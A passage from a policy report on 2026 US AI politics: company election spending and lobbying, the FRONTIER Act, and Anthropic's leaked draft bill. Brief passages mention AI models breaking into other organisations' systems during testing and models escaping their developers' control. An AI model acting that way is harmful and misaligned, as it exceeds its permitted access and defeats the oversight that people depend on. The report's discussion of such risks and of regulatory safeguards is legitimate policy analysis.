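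Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result wasn't a rejection of the law either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against concluding from it that candidates will now avoid AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who sponsored the law, but helped elect another of its supporters. If its donors wanted to change how the district's representative votes on AI, they may have got little for their $8 million, though they may have got more if the aim was to frighten other legislators, since Bores was the best-known author of an AI safety law in the country.

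Nationally, the two sides had spent similar amounts by late June. Fortune (2026) cites a count of $22 million spent by groups that call themselves "pro-innovation" and nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" groups. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, told the magazine it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or failure.

### Company money and personal money

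Reports often describe this contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, which is accurate for Anthropic in that the company itself gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that one $20 million donation arrived in late July, a month after the primary. So at most half of the $40 million could have helped Bores.

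The only money that can be traced to his race is the $3 million that Public First Action passed to a PAC supporting him, less than a sixth of the $19.26 million. Even that $3 million may not all have come from Anthropic, because Public First Action may have other donors. Earle puts the total effort by "Anthropic-affiliated groups" at $10 million, about half of AInauten's figure. The two counts probably include different groups, because an affiliation can mean a company's donation, an employee's donation or merely a shared investor.

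Brockman's donations, however, are his own and not OpenAI's. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, but also in many other companies that might want lighter rules. NOTUS does not name OpenAI among the donors to Leading the Future, but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts it among the companies and people that have together given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. That total combines corporate and personal gifts, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI gave.

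An executive can have political opinions that the company doesn't share. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and his wife gave more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. Hastings now sits on Anthropic's board, but it would be a mistake to count that money as Anthropic's. Brockman's case is less clear, because he helps run OpenAI and gave to a group whose purpose is to influence AI policy. His donations are somewhat stronger evidence of his own views than of OpenAI's.

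In 2025 Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" of company money to its own super PACs, one of them for California, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Voters know whose interests these super PACs represent, which is harder to tell from a name like Leading the Future or Public First Action.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

Companies spend much more steadily on lobbying than on elections. The table gives federal lobbying totals in millions of dollars. The figures for the first half of the year come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and an earlier Issue One count that the Tech Oversight Project republished. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the combined figure comes from Project On Government Oversight's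 *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | Less than 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | Less than 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | Included in the 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | Included in the 7.5 |

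Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, so Google and Microsoft must each have spent less. Over nine months, Meta spent about $19 million.

The combined $7.5 million for the third quarter is hard to reconcile with Issue One's figures. The Project On Government Oversight calculated that it was 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but Issue One's second-quarter figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently. If the growth rate is right and Issue One's figures are the better base, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) also gives lower second-quarter figures than Issue One, $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, perhaps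 partly because Issue One counts Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Anthropic's spending is growing quickly by any of these counts. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. The increase reflects more than its support for safety laws. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's models, and its lobbyists had to negotiate a way out, so it had reason to spend heavily in Washington whatever it thought of the RAISE Act.

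Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Ranking companies by lobbying alone would therefore leave out most of Anthropic's political spending and put it far behind Meta and Google.

### What a lobbying filing leaves out

*AI Lobby Expands* explains that an organisation must file a form every quarter if it discusses specific laws or regulations with federal decision makers or their staff. The organisation reports its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and names its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. According to Anthropic's filing for the second quarter, its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. They discussed export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards,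 military purchasing and AI in health care. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing and privacy.

The company does not have to divide the total among these subjects. Henshall (2024) points out that nobody outside the largest technology companies knows how much of their lobbying money goes to AI. Meta might spend $5 million of its $6 million on social media in one quarter and only $1 million in the next without its total changing.

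A company also doesn't have to disclose in its lobbying filings whether it supports or opposes a bill. Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety in the second quarter, according to Axios. Issue One, a critic of Meta, accuses the company of trying to add full legal immunity for child safety and privacy claims to the Kids Online Safety Act during Senate negotiations. A company that wanted to make the same bill stricter could describe its work in the same words on the form. Issue One's account comes from outside the filings, so it can add information that they leave out.

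Henshall also reports that many companies have publicly welcomed regulation but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. This describes companies in general two years ago, so it doesn't show that a particular company does the same now. But it suggests that a company's endorsement and a line in its lobbying filing shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence for the same position.

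Federal filings also leave out most lobbying of state governments, so the table doesn't show how much companies spent trying to persuade Hochul. New York requires people who lobby its officials to file separate reports.

### Who pays for the advocacy groups

By June, groups that favour more regulation had spent slightly more on elections than their opponents. On lobbying, Truthout describes civil rights and AI governance groups as active in Washington but heavily outspent by companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about elections but closer to the truth about lobbying.

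Trade associations' spending can understate how much their members lobby, because the members also have their own lobbyists. Between April and June, TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying and NetChoice, another association for technology companies, spent $60,000. In the same three months, six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

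Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic. It doesn't formally represent the company, but its support for something Anthropic wants deserves nearly as much caution as a trade association's would. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Public First while he was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so that group is also connected to the network. This connection is weaker than a donation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation was endorsing AI policies before Public First existed.

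Other groups depend on individual donors. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, so it needs corporate money less than most non-profits do. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety organisations, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A safety group with a grant from Coefficient Giving has an indirect financial link to Anthropic. That link would be a poor reason to dismiss the group's arguments, just as Andreessen Horowitz's investments would be a poor reason to dismiss every argument against the RAISE Act. Both are reasons to look for support from people without such ties.

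### When spending contradicts an endorsement

Spending clearly contradicts an endorsement if the same organisation endorses a text and pays to defeat or weaken it. Spending is in tension with the endorsement if the money comes from the organisation's leaders or investors, or if it is used to oppose a politician who wrote the text rather than the text itself. Spending on the same side as the endorsement is consistent with it.

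OpenAI supported the amended RAISE Act, but its president, Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against Bores, who wrote the original bill. A charitable explanation is that Brockman acted for himself. A less charitable one also fits what the company said, because OpenAI had supported the mild law that Hochul negotiated rather than Bores's stricter bill. Someone content with the amended law could still want to keep Bores out of Congress, where he might have tried to pass his original version nationally. On that reading, the statement and the money served the same goal of stopping regulation at about the level of SB 53.

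Andreessen Horowitz's spending is easier to interpret because it is consistent with the firm's public position. The firm opposed AI safety bills in California and then funded a super PAC that opposed the sponsor of one in New York.

Anthropic's spending fits its support for the amended law and for state regulation in general. It fits less well with Clark's June 2025 criticism of the bill that made Bores a target. The company may have become more willing to accept strict rules, as its position in Massachusetts suggests. It may also have cared more about protecting politicians who regulate AI than about the details of one bill.

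Donating $40 million is more convincing than issuing a statement, which costs almost nothing, but the motive could still be commercial interest rather than conviction. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle interviewed about Anthropic, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026. A $40 million donation is about 0.004% of that value, so a law that made the company even 0.01% more valuable would repay the donation more than twice over. The same arithmetic applies to investors in OpenAI who expect to gain from weaker rules.

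## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

In September 2026, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would override the main state laws on frontier models. Developers that dislike the rules in California, New York or Massachusetts can ask Congress to override them all instead of trying to change them one state at a time. But the bill would also put duties on OpenAI that neither California nor New York imposes, so the company's support is harder to interpret than a simple request for preemption.

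### The moratorium that offered nothing in return

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, without any federal rules to replace those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, adopting an amendment from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts.

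Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, developers that want preemption can get it only from Congress.

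Preemption would give developers one set of definitions, deadlines and regulators. It would also protect them from the strictest state's rules, since a company that sells its model nationwide has to comply with Massachusetts law even if no other state regulates it. In March 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary federal testing in exchange for preemption, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In January 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and other organisations asked Congress for something milder than the moratorium. Their *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) supports temporarily overriding "certain" state laws while Congress writes a national framework.

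### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had led the House's AI task force in 2024, which discussed preemption without settling it. The new draft combined preemption with federal duties:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.
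- Outside auditors would examine them twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- CAISI would get a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.
- States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

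Obernolte and Trahan borrowed text for the draft's CAISI provisions from the Future of AI Innovation Act, which many companies and advocacy groups supported in 2024 but which did not pass. DLA Piper (2026) lists it among several older bipartisan bills that the draft incorporates. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also includes a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

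House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called its preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, earlier that week. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but did not think it justified preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law.

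### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would sort companies into three tiers. Any company that has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

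A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. The revenue and spending test covers some companies that the June draft would have missed. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and earns $60 million would have fallen far below the draft's revenue threshold, even though it could train a model as capable as any other company's.

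The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. The verifier sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer must then explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could order the developer to stop training, releasing or using the model. Breaking such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

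The FRONTIER Act is much stricter than SB 53, which has no outside audits and no power to stop a model. But it includes some protections for developers besides preemption. An emergency order would lapse unless the secretary kept finding that the risk was still imminent. Such an order would also be the only way for officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had spent part of that summer negotiating an end to export controls on its models, and every developer had seen how suddenly the federal government could act. The clause might not have blocked those controls if officials had justified them on other grounds. The department could also raise the thresholds for coverage, which would exempt more companies, but only a new law could lower them.

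### Which state laws each text would override

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. A state might argue in court that a duty it enacted in 2025 is not "new."

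The table follows the two texts and the explanations from Trahan's office. "Probably" marks an inference from the wording.

| State law or proposal | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date, on the three subjects |
| California AB 2013 (public summaries of training data) | Overridden | Probably unaffected |
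| Part of California SB 942 (watermarks on AI content) | Overridden | Probably unaffected |
| Independent evaluations proposed in Massachusetts | Probably overridden | Overridden |
| SB 53's protection for whistleblowers | Replaced by federal protection | Probably unaffected |
| Laws on how people and businesses use AI | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft, but the text treated them like any other law it overrode.

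Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, credited comments from researchers, experts and civil society advocates for the improvements on the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The narrower list of subjects fits his account, because advocates had complained about how much the draft would override. But his account doesn't explain why the preemption has no end date, since advocates who opposed three years of it are unlikely to have asked for it to be permanent.

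The sponsors left one gap that might still let states ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act proposed, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. Developers would surely argue in court that it conflicts with the commerce secretary's emergency powers.

### OpenAI turns back to Congress

In mid-July, OpenAI was concentrating on the states because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was "foundering in Washington", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Chris Lehane was lobbying state by state for similar laws, and he made the public case for this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped write SB 53, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's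 support for audits in Illinois.

On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity, all limited to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned but did not name or endorse a federal bill, writing only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

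Lehane did endorse four California bills by name:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 requires parental controls, risk assessments and outside audits for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons.

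All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could no longer affect their wording. It could hardly affect Governor Newsom's decision on SB 813 and AB 1405 either, because he signed them on the day of the post. OpenAI also gave up little in its dispute with the states by supporting the bills. One concerns the safety of minors, an area where the FRONTIER Act explicitly protects state laws, and the other three mostly regulate assessors, auditors and DNA companies. OpenAI could therefore support all four and still want Congress to override the state laws that bind it most directly.

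In the same post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But OpenAI was not on the list of SB 53's supporters in the week of the final vote, and it backed the RAISE Act only after Governor Hochul negotiated a milder version. Lehane was more careful about Massachusetts, where he claimed support only for "independent audits" while OpenAI was asking legislators to drop the independent evaluations.

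At a meeting with lawmakers in Washington on 15 September, Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

### Why September?

Lehane said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills but had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He gave similar reasons for wanting federal rules, citing the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI's later conduct supports this explanation. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

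But in August, OpenAI had argued against the independent evaluations in Massachusetts. If a jump in capabilities justified reconsidering bills in California, it should have made the Massachusetts proposal more attractive too. Lehane's answer is that technical assessments belong at the federal level, where officials can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI's position on the FRONTIER Act could show whether this explains its objection, because the act's verifiers would assess OpenAI about as thoroughly as the Massachusetts evaluators, though at least every six months instead of every 120 days. If the parts of the act OpenAI supports include those assessments, its objection in Massachusetts was probably about who should run them. If it supports only the annual audit, it has asked Congress only for what it already accepted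 in Illinois.

The summer's incidents are another possible reason. After the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI disclosed further intrusions in September, including into government websites. Lehane proposed requiring developers to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's systems during testing. After such incidents, a company may expect new rules and try to help write them. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about capabilities, since a weaker model could not have broken in.

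OpenAI's planned share sale may also have influenced the endorsement. Investors dislike legal risks they cannot price, and a company can describe one federal law in a prospectus more easily than a dozen unfinished state bills. There is no direct evidence of this influence, though, and OpenAI had wanted a single national standard long before.

Preemption best explains why OpenAI would like this bill. The super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund was campaigning for a national framework that would override state rules. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's state and federal positions are consistent when viewed as positions on who gets to write the rules. Lehane's post doesn't mention preemption, but OpenAI would not need to ask for it if the company expected the bill to include it.

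Preemption is a weaker explanation for the timing, because the bill had included it since 23 July and OpenAI waited more than seven weeks. In between, new evidence emerged from OpenAI's own models, and the Massachusetts proposal advanced, passing the state Senate the day after Obernolte introduced the bill. The threat of a stricter state law made preemption more valuable, so it could still have been a motive despite the delay. OpenAI probably had several of these motives. The most informative missing fact is whether it would support the same duties without the preemption clause.

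### Where other developers stood

OpenAI's rivals were clearer about their views on the pace of AI than about their views on H.R. 9925. Anthropic had its own draft bill to promote. In an essay on 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down improvements to its models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems. Sam Altman agreed and matched the commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

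None of this is an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act. Someone can agree that AI is advancing too fast and still object to licensed verifiers, emergency orders or the loss of state laws. But Amodei's commitment suggests that Anthropic would tolerate outside assessment. Google had objected in Massachusetts that there were no agreed standards for evaluations, a problem the FRONTIER Act handles better. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one with room for clients, and the department would have to set minimum requirements for the assessments.

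### The coalition letter

On 16 September, the day after Lehane's announcement, 20 advocacy groups and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. They set out the minimum they would expect from any federal law on frontier AI, but did not name the FRONTIER Act.

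| What the coalition asked for | What the FRONTIER Act provides | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding safety standards set by government, not companies | Section 3: the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Section 4: developers choose their own risk thresholds | Partial |
| Mandatory, independent audits | Section 4: annual audits of large developers. Section 5: licensed verifiers for the very largest | Full |
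| Transparent evaluations | Sections 4 and 5: developers publish summaries and redacted reports within 30 days | Partial |
| More examination of models before they are deployed | Section 5: verifiers also assess internal use, but no outside assessment has to come before a release | Partial |
| A federal floor that states can exceed | Section 9: states may not add duties on the three subjects | Opposite |

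The demand for government standards is the hardest to score. Under the bill, verifiers would judge developers against a government definition, which treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to be worth $200 billion to society and estimates a 1% chance that it causes a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the developer's precautions would be acceptable. Many of the signatories believe that AI could threaten human survival, and they would probably not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. Much would depend on the department's minimum requirements, which could be strict or require almost nothing.

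The coalition also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The FRONTIER Act's duties are stricter than SB 53's on almost every subject that both cover, so the objection doesn't describe that exchange well. It better describes what might happen to laws that states have not passed yet. The Massachusetts evaluations would be more frequent than the federal ones, and states could not tighten their audit rules in response to what they learned from a future incident.

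Americans for Responsible Innovation is linked to Anthropic's political money through Brad Carson. The demand to preserve state laws suits Anthropic, which has supported them, more than the demand that companies should not set the rules. The signatories are varied enough that they were probably not all speaking for one developer, and several had opposed preemption before Anthropic gave money to Public First Action.

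### One national rule or several

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The burden of a patchwork depends on whether the rules conflict or only differ in strictness. For most incidents, New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, so a developer that always meets it satisfies both. Evaluations are harder to combine. If five states copied Massachusetts and each required its own approved evaluators, a developer would need 15 evaluations a year. At $5 million each, they would cost $75 million, compared with $10 million for two federal assessments. The largest companies could afford that, but their safety staff would spend much of the year explaining the same model to different evaluators.

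A better argument for federal rules is that some of the work requires federal powers. Classified information may help an assessor judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and few state agencies have access to it. A federal order could also stop a model everywhere at once.

OpenAI also argued in its August 2025 letter to Newsom that consistent federal guidelines would "level the playing field for start-ups". This argument is less convincing for frontier laws, because the revenue thresholds in California and New York already exempt most start-ups from the main duties.

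Much of the case against a single rule concerns who would enforce it. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the minimum requirements and licenses the verifiers. An administration that disliked the law could write weak requirements, or it could license nobody, and then the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. That same month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers that broke duties written into the bill itself, such as the annual audit and the 72-hour incident report. This is a real safeguard, but the bill gives the attorneys general no power to make the department write stricter requirements or license verifiers.

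Congress is also slow to correct its mistakes, and if the clause had no end date, states would have to wait for Congress to fix them. Obernolte and Trahan could answer much of this objection by restoring the three-year limit from their draft, or by letting state laws take effect again if the department missed its deadlines. Developers would then have uniform rules only while the federal system worked.

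In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune (2026) that AI developers lack clear legal obligations and that a federal framework would fix this. The Alliance had opposed preemption in June, and it signed the coalition letter in September, so it wanted a federal law that left stronger state laws in place.

### The accord and the missing vote

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action on the bill since the day Obernolte introduced it, when it was referred to two committees. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. IAPP judged that the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November elections might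 be remote.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies promised to control their work more closely, set up teams to oversee it, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee check the auditors' findings. These promises resemble the audit sections of the FRONTIER Act, but the accord is voluntary, while under the bill a developer that skipped its audit could face a penalty of $1 million a day.

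The coalition had warned 13 days earlier that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. OpenAI signed the accord less than three weeks after Lehane wrote that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments". He had also proposed voluntary industry standards as an immediate step, so signing was consistent with his position. The accord may still have weakened the case for the bill, since a hesitant legislator could say the companies had already agreed to audits.

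The California bills fared better. Newsom signed SB 1119 as part of a package of child safety laws shortly after he signed SB 813 and AB 1405. It is unclear whether he also signed AB 1864. OpenAI deserves little credit for these laws because it announced its support only after the legislature had finished its work on them.

By early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's endorsement had weakened one argument against it, since opponents could no longer claim that every leading developer found federal audits unworkable. But the endorsement could not resolve the dispute over state laws, change the White House's preference for voluntary measures or secure floor time in the House. It was also partial, so undecided legislators could not tell from it whether OpenAI would accept a compromise on preemption. A legislator who wanted to keep state laws could agree with OpenAI about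 audits and still vote against the bill.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' gains in November, but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If a new version kept the same audits but weakened the preemption clause, OpenAI's response would show whether it wanted the audits or preemption more.

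## Anthropic's own proposals for legislation

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates who had often sided with the company attacked the bill within days, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules.

### How the draft reached Congress

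Companies and trade associations often give legislators proposed wording. Legislators can rewrite or ignore it, but the first full text easily becomes the starting point for negotiation, and members who later vote on it may not know who wrote it.

Anthropic's draft grew out of a framework it released in June alongside an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company then shared a version with "a small number of congressional offices". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable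 and Troubling*.

On 7 December, Amodei added that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). The draft is therefore weak evidence of his own views, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for, since the offices that received it had good reason to treat it as the company's position.

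Anthropic may have delayed a federal bill before the leak. In July, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The sources were anonymous, and Anthropic may have found the bill either too weak or too strict.

### The disputed clauses

Much of the draft resembled the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and federal rules would override the main state laws on frontier AI. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

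The objections were to what the draft left out or made difficult. Hashim (2026) goes through them clause by clause in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If one evaluator wanted six weeks, full access and $5 million, and another wanted a week and $500,000, the draft would let a developer hire the second.

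The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If evaluators saw a 5% chance that a model would cause $100 billion in damage within a year, the expected harm would be $5 billion, but a judge might well find that the risk wasn't imminent.

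The court would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

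Nat Purser of AVERI objected that the draft was too rigid, since only another act of Congress could make its rules stricter. She argued that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

Encode had been Anthropic's ally on SB 53 but was evidently still willing to criticize the company. Hashim also links to criticism from Alex Bores, even though groups with ties to Anthropic had spent money on his campaign.

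Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act in the draft, including its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He read the rest as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" that wanted to protect itself. That reading fits the draft, which came a few months after the export controls on Anthropic's models and would have stopped any agency other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

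### What Anthropic conceded

Cimino accepted some of the criticism. He said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

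He also said that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. This may be compatible with the ban on other agencies suspending models, because an export control can restrict who uses a model without suspending it for everyone.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, objected that some AI disasters could not be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He accepted that a company circulates the law it is asking for rather than its ideal one, but thought that offering such a text as a template was itself a bad sign. Cimino gave a partly tactical explanation, writing that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation somewhere.

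The leak remains useful to outsiders because it gives them a company's exact wording, dated before any bill that might copy it. If a later bill tells judges to decide "without deference", they will know to look for the source in the leaked text.

### The November proposal

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published what he called "an early outline" of legislation. He was mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

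- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do.
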